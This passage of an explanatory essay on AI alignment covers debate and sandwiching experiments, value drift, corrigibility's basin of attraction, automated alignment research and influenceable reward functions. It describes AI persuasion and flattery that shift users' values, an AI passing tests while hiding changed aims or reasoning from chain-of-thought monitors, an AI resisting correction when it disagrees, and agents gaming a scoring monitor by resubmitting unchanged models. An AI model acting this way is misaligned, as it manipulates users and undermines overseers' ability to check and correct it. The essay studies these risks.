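Researchers cannot run HCH, but they can test other ways of helping an overseer to judge work that she couldn't judge alone. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one, called *debate*, in 2018. Two AIs argue for different answers, a human judge picks the winner, and developers train both AIs to win. Its proposers hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. If one AI told the researcher that a drug was safe, and she had no time to check all 400 patients' records, the other AI could direct her to the three that showed liver damage.

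*Sandwiching*, a type of experiment that Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021, tests whether such help works. The experimenters choose a task on which an AI knows more than non-experts but less than available experts. The non-experts do the task with the AI's help, and the experimenters compare their answers with the experts'. In an early version, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model answered test questions better than either the model alone or people working alone.

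The early debate experiments mostly used questions about long stories. Debaters could read the story, but judges saw only the passages that debaters quoted. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

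Judges in those experiments had little reason to care which answer was right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case by asking people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Judges were about 10% more accurate overall with a debate between two AIs than with advice from one AI. The gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream views but only 4.7% for sceptics. Debate can therefore help people with strong opinions, but how much it helps may depend on what those opinions are.

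*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. Language models of different strengths played the overseer and the overseen in four games. The researchers used the results to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9%. Across a gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. The overseers were models, so these results may not apply to people, but they give little support to the idea that an overseer can safely check a much stronger AI.

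Debate also has a known theoretical weakness. A dishonest AI might support a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. If the honest AI can't find the wrong step, it can only tell the judge that there must be one, and a judge who checks one step at random has a 99.9% chance of missing it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules under which an honest AI can win without much more computing power than its opponent (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025). Their proof assumes that the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of the steps.

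Nearly all these experiments measure whether judges correctly answer questions whose answers the experimenters already know. This is a sensible place to start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the judges had improved. But there is no known correct answer to whether the researcher should leave medicine for mathematics. If she changed her mind after hearing a debate about it, she might have learned something about herself or just been persuaded by the better speaker. The experiments also record a judge's verdict without testing whether the debate changed what the judge cares about. A randomised trial like the doctors' could begin to test this by including a comparison group who read the same facts without any arguments.

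### Whether the overseer's values survive

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that an AI could damage people's values while trying to help them. Image-recognition programs often fail on pictures unlike those they learned from. They also fail on *adversarial examples*, ordinary pictures with small changes chosen to cause a mistake. Dai sees no reason to expect human value judgements to be free of similar faults. People may judge sensibly only within a fairly small range of situations, and a capable AI could take them outside it.

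He describes several ways this could happen. An AI might give people new powers so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It might offer pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, with an effect like video game addiction but stronger. By trying to find what people like most, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples. It might also answer a request for moral advice with an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

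All of these could happen in a laboratory run by a perfectly obedient AI. If the AI made mathematics more absorbing for the researcher each day because she approved of each change, after a year she might approve of things that would have appalled her at the start, and a record of her approvals would show no failure.

Dai's second concern is deliberate manipulation by AIs that serve other people. He thinks attackers have an advantage over defenders because they can easily measure success. They only need to check whether the target has adopted the new values, so an AI can learn from many attempts. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. The researcher could protect herself by cutting off all contact with others, but she would lose the conversations through which people usually improve their values. Dai adds that people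 with complicated values and moral doubts may be easier to manipulate than people who are sure of a few simple aims.

One AI safety researcher replied that humans, unlike image classifiers, can notice when they are in unfamiliar territory and reason carefully. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but said that both can be wrong in the same direction. Cults and Nazism show that human persuaders have already misled both. Another participant trusted instinct more than reflection, because a gut feeling that killing is wrong may stop someone whose grand theory requires killing a whole class of people. If that is right, an overseer's approval may be less reliable "after enough thought".

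Evidence since 2018 has made Dai's concern more plausible. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

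These studies measure changes in opinions and behaviour, which can come from new beliefs without any change in values. Persuasion can also correct mistakes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had accepted by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The same skill can be used to manipulate or to help, which supports Dai's point that defenders will struggle to tell the two apart. A judge has little protection against a single AI that out-argues champions. Debate gives her a second, equally skilled AI to argue against the first, which helps her if the truth gives the second AI some advantage.

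Flattery is closer to the harm Dai described, because it can arise without anyone intending it, as it did in OpenAI's April 2025 update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. An AI trained on such ratings would learn to give more of the answers that were changing its overseers.

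Severe cases seem to be rare in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe signs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate the troubling conversations more highly than others. The study could not follow users afterwards to see whether their values had changed, and it would miss a shift too gradual to stand out in one conversation.

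Christiano accepts that people behave badly in some situations, that deliberating well is hard, and that manipulating someone's values is much easier, but he disagrees with Dai about how urgent this is. Dai put the risk that well-meaning AI would corrupt human values above 20%, assuming that superhuman AI arrived within 20 subjective years. Christiano thought working on this problem was perhaps a tenth as valuable as working on getting AI to try to do what its overseers want. He argues that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and the decline of religion may have changed values over the last few centuries more than AI will, and in ways that people did not endorse. An AI trying to help would at least try to limit its influence. He also suspects that the main obstacle is indifference, since most people make little effort to control how their values change.

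The comparison with schooling is a fair reminder that AI is not the only source of drift, but it is weak reassurance. Earlier changes took generations, and schools were not chosen from millions of tested versions for how much pupils would approve of them. Christiano himself thinks AI may be especially good at tasks with quick feedback. Because persuasion gives quick feedback while moral philosophy gives almost none, AI could become better at changing people's minds before it is any good at helping them decide what to think. He hopes that debate and methods that break questions into parts will narrow this gap. An AI that tries to limit its influence also needs some way to tell legitimate influence from illegitimate influence.

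His other reply is that an AI could follow the judgement of overseers in a protected environment, rather than that of people living in the changed world. In an extreme version, someone would live in isolation, or even in cold storage, while AIs managed the competition outside. She would reflect at her own pace and take control of her resources when she was ready. This would shield her from addictive products and hostile persuaders without a theory of her preference, much as a saved copy protects an emulation. Dai did not find the scheme fully satisfactory. Isolation would protect her values only from outside influences, and long reflection could change them too. She would also come out into a world she did not understand, and would probably need an AI to explain it.

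## Whether small errors in values grow or correct themselves

An overseer will make some mistakes about what she wants, and an enhanced person may lose a little of what she valued with each treatment. How much this matters depends on whether small errors shrink or add up over time. If they shrink by themselves, rough judgement is enough, and the medical researcher's doctors only have to keep her close to her old values. If they add up, a series of treatments that each look harmless can ruin her values, and the doctors would have to detect changes much too small for her friends to notice. The case for a formal theory is then much stronger.

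One of the critics in the 2010 exchange argued that errors add up. A system is *stable* if it returns to where it was after a small disturbance, as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. The critic saw nothing that would return a changed person to her old preference. Suppose a treatment makes the researcher care slightly less about sick children. She now thinks this is the right amount to care, so she has no reason to undo the change. The next treatment may change her preference in some other direction, but nobody will design it to reverse the last one. Her preference drifts from where it started, though no single step looks dangerous. On this view, the drift stops only when someone learns to hold a preference fixed, and by then her preference is no longer the original one.

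The defender of emulation replied that nobody knew this, since human values are still changing and might yet settle. The critic's argument also has a gap, because it applies only to changes in exact preference. Someone whose ordinary preferences had changed, but not their exact preference, would still have a reason to change back. The compulsive gambler is probably an example.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

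Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that a corrigible AI would correct its own errors. Most agents with goals would build successors that share those goals, including any mistakes in them. A corrigible AI would instead build successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may slightly misunderstand those preferences, but it can still tell that she would want it to understand them better, so it helps her correct the misunderstanding. Christiano calls the range of designs from which this process leads to acceptable results a "broad basin of attraction". Developers would then only have to get close enough to the right design.

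He thinks the basin is broad because corrigible behaviour depends on easy predictions. An AI can predict that the researcher wants it to stop when she presses the off switch, and that she doesn't want it to lie to her, without knowing whether she prefers medicine to mathematics. He expects more capable AIs to make such predictions better.

Whether a small error in values corrects itself depends largely on why the AI defers to the person it works for. If it defers only because it wants the same cure she does and thinks obeying her is the best way to get it, a slight disagreement about which cure is best gives it a reason to resist her. Christiano therefore prefers an approval-directed AI, which takes account of her wish to be able to correct it.

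He calls the essay rambling and its argument not at all formal. He accepts that some small changes would push an AI out of the basin, and that an AI which learned to be corrigible from examples might fail in situations unlike those examples. A participant in a later discussion compared such an AI to a space probe that receives new software by radio. Engineers on Earth can keep improving the probe's software, including the program that receives their signals, but if they upload a broken version of that program, they can never correct it.

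The researcher has no similar automatic protection. She might decide to let her earlier self's wishes guide her next treatment, but nobody designed her to do so, and a treatment could weaken that resolve along with her other values.

### A simple model of drift

A small model shows how much the two views differ. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not measure anything real. Let *x* be how far someone's values have moved from the original ones in some direction. It starts at 0, and by the original values a deviation of 1 is intolerable. Each step, which could be a treatment or a new version of an AI, adds a random error that averages zero and has a typical size of 0.1 (its standard deviation). Some process may also remove a fraction *k* of the distance between the values and a target *b*:

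*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − *k*(*x*ₙ − *b*) + error.

In the critic's view there is no correction, so *k* is 0. The errors still partly cancel, so the typical deviation after *n* steps is 0.1 × √*n*, which reaches 1 after 100 steps.

Now suppose that *b* is 0, the original values, and that each step removes a tenth of the existing deviation. The remaining nine tenths carry 0.9², or 81%, of the variance (the square of the typical deviation), and the new error adds 0.01. The variance *s*² therefore stops growing when

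*s*² = 0.81*s*² + 0.01,

which gives a typical deviation *s* of about 0.23. It stays there after a hundred steps or a million.

Errors can also reinforce themselves. Someone whose values have shifted might listen less to the friends who would have pointed out the shift, and so shift faster. If each step enlarged the existing deviation by 10%, the typical deviation would pass 1 at the 17th step.

The target may be wrong too. If *b* is 0.8, the values settle around 0.8, still with a spread of 0.23. The correction counteracts the random errors but not the error in the target. For roughly the first 70 steps, the values would typically be closer to the original without correction. Similarly, when an owner keeps restarting an emulation from a saved copy, each restart erases the changes made since the copy was saved but restores any error in the copy.

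The basin's width also matters a great deal. Suppose *b* is 0 again, but correction stops for good once the deviation passes some limit, as the space probe stops receiving commands after a bad upload. If the errors follow a bell curve, the values will stay inside a limit of 1 for about 100,000 steps on average, but inside a limit of 0.5 for only about 100. Knowing that a basin exists is therefore of little use without some idea of how large it is compared with the errors.

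Real values can change in many ways at once, and correction may not cover all of them. If values varied in ten independent directions and correction worked in nine, the deviation in the tenth would still reach 1 after 100 steps. One person who discussed Christiano's idea said that an AI can change in an enormous number of ways, so correction seems unlikely to work in all of them. Another replied that training and redesign change an AI in relatively few kinds of ways, and correction needs to cover only those.

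### An overseer who is wrong about her own values

Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, raises the problem that a corrigible AI moves towards its overseer's preferences as she understands them, and she may misunderstand them. She might give too much weight to a popular religion or ideology. She might have no interest in arguments against her moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with her, as many powerful people do. She might also be too trusting of new experiences or changes to her own mind. Dai notes that this assumes people can be wrong about their own values, which some philosophers deny.

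Dai argues that we can conclude a corrigible AI is safe only if we assume that human values have a broad basin of attraction of their own, so that people and AI together will reach the right values from a distorted start. But if that assumption holds, an AI that tried to learn human values directly and act on them would not need to get them exactly right either, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage over that approach.

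One commenter defended corrigibility's advantage, arguing that a corrigible AI is less likely to make a mistake permanent. An AI that acts on its best guess about human values may make that guess permanent, whereas a corrigible one lets people change their minds. Dai answered that an overseer with bad habits of thought could make her own mistakes permanent. Developers might even be better off with an AI that learns values, because they could examine what it had learned about how people want their values to change, and stop if it looked unsafe. This would require them to be able to read an AI's learned values and recognise bad ones.

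Another commenter replied to Dai more generally, guessing that the basin is broad if people are careful enough, though it may be thin in some directions. A careful reasoner looks for her mistakes using her best current idea of what counts as a mistake, and she revises that idea too. The commenter thought it harder to be wrong about general principles of good thinking than about particular moral questions, and pointed out that people can observe which principles work in practice. If the reasoner starts close enough to the truth, she may remove mistakes faster than she makes new ones. In the model, *b* itself would then shrink. An overseer who removed 5% of her remaining error at each step would have less than 1% of the original error left after 100 steps.

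This is persuasive for values that rest on mistakes of fact or logic. If the researcher's reasoning leads her to predict experimental results badly, the experiments will show it. It is less clear what would expose a purely moral mistake, since she may approve of her conclusions whether they are right or wrong. Dai also doubted that humanity would be careful enough. By his own generous estimate, the equivalent of three people worked full-time on how philosophical reasoning, or people's preferences about their own preferences, bear on the danger from AI.

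Even a process that corrects itself may have more than one stable outcome. Another commenter imagined several generations living with a corrigible AI. The AI helps shape their society, their society shapes what they want, and what they want determines how they correct the AI. Each change might look reasonable to the people alive at the time, but one series of changes could lead to a good society and another to a world where everyone has a wire in the brain's pleasure centre and nobody objects.

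The commenter proposed a rough test for when people today would be right to object to such a future. Under this test, a change has damaged humans if it leaves them unable to survive as hunter-gatherers and rebuild a civilisation, and their approval should then count for much less. The test requires no theory of preference, and it would class the people with the wires as damaged. But it would also class anyone who needs insulin to live as damaged, and a population that was healthy, resourceful and cruel would pass.

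### Influence that nobody can avoid

A corrigible AI is supposed to leave its overseer in control of her own values. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, argues that in important cases it cannot do this without first working out what her values are. He imagines an ageing billionaire who wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photograph albums. The billionaire will not have time to look at all of them, so the valet could change how he divides the money by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A fair valet would choose a representative selection.

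But it is not always clear what would be fair. The billionaire may say that he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some coaxing. The billionaire may be losing his memory and want to choose as he would have in his prime, but misremember it. Or he may decide to give to charity instead and ask the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, health or animals, since any of these would fit the billionaire's vague ideas, and the valet's choice will help determine what the billionaire comes to value.

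Developers could forbid lies, threats and emotional abuse, and Armstrong thinks an AI could learn to avoid them. But the ban would achieve little if the AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation. He concludes that people would have to judge the AI by its results, comparing what a person came to value with what that person should have come to value. An AI able to make that comparison would already have largely worked out human values, and could simply act on them. Armstrong allows that the AI might only need to identify a range of acceptable results. He also thinks that weaker kinds of corrigibility, such as giving accurate answers and having no incentive to manipulate, could help people while they build safer systems.

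In the discussion below Armstrong's essay, Christiano answered that people can ask the AI what it is trying to do. If asked whether he wanted an AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. So if the AI admitted that it was trying to do this, he would tell it to stop, and a corrigible AI would obey. If it gave a misleading answer, further questions would probably reveal inconsistencies unless it lied elaborately. He hoped that tests could distinguish a well-behaved AI from one making such an effort to deceive, because the two are so different.

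Another participant applied the same idea to charities. An AI that steers the billionaire to focus on administrative costs is helping him if it does so because he is frugal, but not if it does so because costs are easy for it to evaluate, even though it may use the same words in both cases.

Armstrong replied that an AI can mislead people with true answers. If asked about its aim, it might honestly say that it was helping the billionaire write his will as well as he could. Dai added that even a truthful AI with no hidden aim could convince someone of a wrong moral view if its understanding of moral philosophy was slightly biased, and that sensible questions might not expose the problem.

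Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want, and did not expect it to remove all moral error. He also confirmed that the AI should follow the overseer's current values, even though the AI may have changed them. Dai pointed out that the basin then moves with the overseer. If the target in the model wandered in random steps of 0.05, it would typically be 1 away from the original values after 400 steps, and a perfectly corrigible AI would have followed it. Dai also worried that small errors in the AI's idea of how the overseer wants their values to change could compound.

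Christiano's method would let people identify deliberate manipulation without a theory of preference, if they can find out what an AI is trying to do. To determine whether an honest conversation has preserved someone's values, they would still need a standard for judging either the result or the way the person reached it.

### What testing can and cannot correct

In practice, engineers do most of the correcting in AI development by testing a system, finding faults and fixing them. A basin of attraction would help because an almost corrigible AI would cooperate with their fixes. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, has proposed going further and making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work has tested the proposal.

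Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that this process will quickly fix the faults that engineers can see and then have nothing left to learn from, while the worst faults remain. He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship and promising a customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of use, when it can only be tested on a lake. Tests on the lake soon reveal leaks and poor handling. After that, most of the work is estimating how the ocean differs from the lake, for example how hard the waves will strike and how much the parts will wear. A careful builder can do this by testing the strength of each part and calculating what the whole ship will bear, but someone who only changed the design until it stopped failing on the lake would have no assurance that it would survive the ocean.

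The lake stands for an AI that has little power and has learned little since its training. The ocean stands for the same AI after it has helped to run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about its aims. Gillen uses human examples to describe faults that might appear only then. People can have a wish that they never consider until they have the means to fulfil it. They can behave well from a habit that they drop once they examine it. Some keep themselves honest by imagining what a mentor would say, and stop doing this once they think they know more than the mentor. Engineers usually respond to bad behaviour by training the AI on the examples they have found. The evidence of the fault then disappears, whether the training removed the cause or only taught the AI to pass the tests.

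In terms of the model, the engineers correct the deviations they can measure, while the others go on accumulating.

Gillen considers the objection that every fault the engineers fix improves the chances of success. He agrees, but thinks the benefit soon levels off. Another objection is that the engineers could introduce the new conditions gradually and keep testing throughout. He answers that an AI capable enough to discover that it would rather not be corrected could probably also recognise a test and pass it. Engineers might hope to catch such a change in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many AI systems write out before they answer. Gillen replies that the AI may not have thought of the problem before the conditions change, and that it can plan some of what it writes without writing the plan down.

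A commenter asked why the AI would not notice a change in itself and report it while it still wanted people to correct it. Gillen accepted that this could sometimes happen but thought many changes would be too quick, since people who realise that a habit works against them usually stop endorsing it at once. Another participant answered that people who lose their religion often do so in stages and have specific doubts long before they leave. Gillen called this a decent analogy and agreed that someone in a pastor's position can sometimes intervene in time. A third commenter expected a more capable AI to do more of the correcting itself, which would keep the process going as long as its help was trustworthy on average.

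Gillen concludes that this route to very capable AI is "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this estimate by imagining many possible designs and the faults that each could hide. He acknowledges that this method could exaggerate the risk by encouraging people to think of far-fetched faults, though it could also miss real ones. His argument gives good reason to think that passing tests doesn't justify high confidence. It gives much weaker support to the claim that failure is almost certain, because that depends on how different the ocean is from the lake. One reader observed that if the ocean's storms were only a little rougher than the lake's, a ship built to twice the necessary strength would survive.

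His remedy is mainly a theory of the AI. He wants designs in which developers can identify an AI's beliefs and desires and predict how these will change as it learns. A developer could do this without a mathematical account of what the overseer prefers, as long as the AI's settled desire was to let the overseer correct it.

### Automating the search for corrections

Recent experiments show how much testing can achieve when good tests already exist. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct other models. The researchers chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small model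 for about half an hour and receive scores on three to five benchmarks whose questions the agent never saw. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly to longer conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

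In another experiment, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This gives some support to the hope that each system can help correct a slightly more capable successor, but the experiment covers only one step, between models of nearly equal ability.

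These results count against the idea that training on visible faults teaches a model only to pass the test. The corrections carried over to conditions the agents had not seen, but only when the researchers varied the tests. Methods that the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. The hidden benchmarks and the audits also tested for faults that people had already described. In terms of Gillen's comparison, the researchers showed that the ship still floats in other parts of the lake.

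A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to get high scores might tamper with the scoring. They did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, so the experiments provide little evidence about drift over many steps.

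When nobody has described a fault, the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against", in the paper's words. The researchers suggest training a model to forecast new faults from those that appeared in earlier systems, and turning a few examples of a newly found fault into a full test. These methods would extend the range of faults that engineers can correct, but they would not yet help the medical researcher's doctors, who have no agreed examples of a mind that became far more capable and kept its values, or of one that lost them without anyone noticing.

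## Judging how values change instead of what they become

The medical researcher approves of the values she holds at the time, both before and after her treatment. If her doctors judge the treatment by her earlier values, they may hold her to opinions she has outgrown, but almost any treatment will pass if they use her later ones.

The doctors could instead ask how the change came about. When a man leaves his house to his nurse and his children contest the will, judges ask whether he understood what he was signing and whether anyone pressured him, not whether the nurse deserved the house. If doctors could assess treatments this way, they would not need to know the researcher's exact preference.

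### Actions that change the reward function

Most methods of value learning assume that a person's reward function never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her later one, and it can also influence what she will want. If its developers trained it to maximise her satisfaction, it may satisfy her more by soothing her worries about her health than by improving her diet.

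Carroll and colleagues add a *cognitive state*, *θ*, to the situations and actions used in inverse reinforcement learning. It includes everything about a person that affects how she would rate the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change *θ* as well as the world. These reward functions represent ordinary preferences, since each is whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person in that state. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a person's "true reward function", if she has one.

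In the paper's main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. He is a conspiracy theorist at the next step if it does, and his usual self if it doesn't. The usual Bob values seeing conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10, while the conspiracy theorist values seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, starting with the usual Bob, the totals are as follows.

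| What the AI does | Usual Bob's ratings | Conspiracy theorist's ratings | Bob's ratings at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows them | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always shows them | −300 | 300 | 100 |

In the last column, Bob hates what he sees at the first step and loves it at the next two, so an AI that maximises the ratings he gives at each step will convert him. With only two steps, converting him would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20, so the AI would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a change is certain to work, can't be undone and would raise a person's long-run average rating, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make it. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period come close to this case, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

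The paper then gives a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she gives −100 to being nudged and 10 to being left alone. Once she has exercised, she gives 100 to being nudged and −100 to being left alone. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the AI to convert Bob, and no rule that uses only the numbers can approve one and reject the other. A fuller description might include whatever makes the cases different, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are mostly false. Carroll and colleagues accept that this could help, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant from real people.

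### Whose ratings count

The paper compares eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose ratings they use. The table shows what an AI following each notion would do to Bob and to Derek, who comes from an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could get him to become a poet, but he would then dislike being one.

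| Ratings that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| His own at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| His own at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| His own at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Those he would have given at each moment if the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| His own at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
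| His own now, ignoring later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Those of one self that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| Those of every self he could become, each of whom must rate the AI's conduct at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Using the ratings at the start can fail to protect people from influence, as in Derek's case, where the surest way to satisfy his present ambition is to turn him into someone who regrets it. It can also lock people into the preferences they start with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. Using the ratings at the end gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this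 rule, since people rate an answer after reading it, which may help explain why models flatter them.

Under two of the rules, the AI leaves both men alone whatever the designers choose, but it also leaves Diana alone. The requirement that every self agree is especially strict because any self the AI could bring about has a veto. Before correcting a person's false belief about vaccines, an assistant would need the approval of the fanatic it could have turned that person into, even though it never will.

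Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution. They prove that once someone has decided whose ratings count, the problem reduces to an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, but this doesn't help with the decision. Their examples are deliberately simple, and each needs only to show that a rule can fail. They judge for themselves which outcomes are acceptable, and say that readers may disagree. They are also looking for a single rule for every situation. Designers could choose a sensible rule for Bob and a different one for Diana, though this becomes impractical for a system that influences people's hobbies, politics and travel plans at once.

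The same paper gives some reason to think that people can manage without such a rule. It points out that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a unified theory of how to help someone who is changing. Teachers and friends regularly give such help, but they have much less power over other people's preferences than the AI has over Bob's, so their success may not carry over to the AI.

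### Measuring a shift against a baseline

Designers who cannot say which preferences are right might still be able to limit how far an AI shifts people's preferences from what they would otherwise have been. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users. At each step, a recommender offered a list of items and the user chose one. The user's preferences then shifted towards whatever the recommender made easy to enjoy. The experimenters made users with some preferences more predictable than others, so that a recommender could gain by shifting users towards those preferences.

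They needed a baseline for how preferences would change without interference. The ideal baseline would be how a user's tastes would develop if she could access and take in everything. As a rough substitute, they used the tastes she would develop if the recommender chose at random. They also used her initial tastes as a standard. They trained one recommender only to maximise engagement and another to do well by all three standards, weighted equally. The scores below are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

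| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Engagement only | All three standards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those she would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The recommender built for engagement scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' original tastes. The recommender trained with the penalty got about 30% less engagement but did far better by both baselines. Its higher total is unsurprising, since the experimenters trained it to maximise that total. It is more interesting that the method still worked when a program had to learn from past choices how users' preferences change. Recommenders trained on this learned model had true totals of 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The model estimated these totals at 7.17 and 15.15, so it more than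 doubled the harmful recommender's total but still ranked the two correctly.

The experimenters gave the program the rule by which users turn preferences into choices. A moderately wrong rule made its predictions only slightly worse, but without a rule the program would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating people's preferences from the way they act on them. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that real people are more complicated than the users in their experiment, and that they designed the experiment so that manipulation would be rewarded.

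For the researcher's doctors, the nearest equivalent of the random recommender is the untreated group in a randomised trial. The doctors could compare her with that group without knowing which values are correct, but they would be treating every departure from the baseline as suspect. A recommender that penalises all such departures would discourage a teenager from discovering a love of physics as readily as from joining a cult.

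### Consent to an unfamiliar life

One obvious standard is *informed consent*, since people who agree to a change usually have less to complain about than people who have it forced on them. Doctors already use this standard, which requires the patient to be competent, understand the treatment's likely effects, and be free to refuse.

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that the researcher could understand enough. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Her best-known example is having a first child. A couple can read about other parents' sleep and happiness, but Paul thinks they cannot know what being a parent will be like for them, and so cannot assign it a value as expected utility theory requires. Similarly, the researcher's doctors can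 tell her how many earlier patients changed careers, but they cannot show her what it will be like to love mathematics she cannot follow.

Consent still has value. Surgeons accept it from patients who have never experienced the recovery, and Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience because they want to find out who they will become. The researcher could consent on that basis, but she would be agreeing to have her values changed, which is not evidence that they will survive. Similarly, if a woman freely and knowingly joins an order of nuns that will teach her to stop caring about her old ambitions, her consent helps make the change permissible, but the change still does not preserve her values.

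Consent also gives the whole decision to the person who exists now, although the later researcher will live with the result for perhaps forty years.

### Endorsement from before and after

Doctors could require the approval of both the earlier and the later researcher. This resembles the paper's strictest rule, but only two selves have to approve. It would reject any treatment the woman opposed beforehand, however glad she might be afterwards, so it would also reject Diana's exercise. Paul's parents show a weakness in relying on later approval. Many people who never wanted children are devoted to the ones they have, but the experience they are judging produced that devotion. They would probably have approved afterwards whether or not the change fit their earlier values.

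In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a less strict alternative, in which people value a possible life by taking a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves in that life would value it. Past selves can count because a person may owe them something, as when someone who gave up her twenties to train as a doctor considers leaving medicine.

A simple version of this proposal can be applied to Bob. If the AI never shows him conspiracy theories, only the usual Bob exists, and his ratings total 30. If it always shows them, both Bobs exist. When the usual Bob has weight *w*, conversion is worth

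−300*w* + 300(1 − *w*) = 300 − 600*w*.

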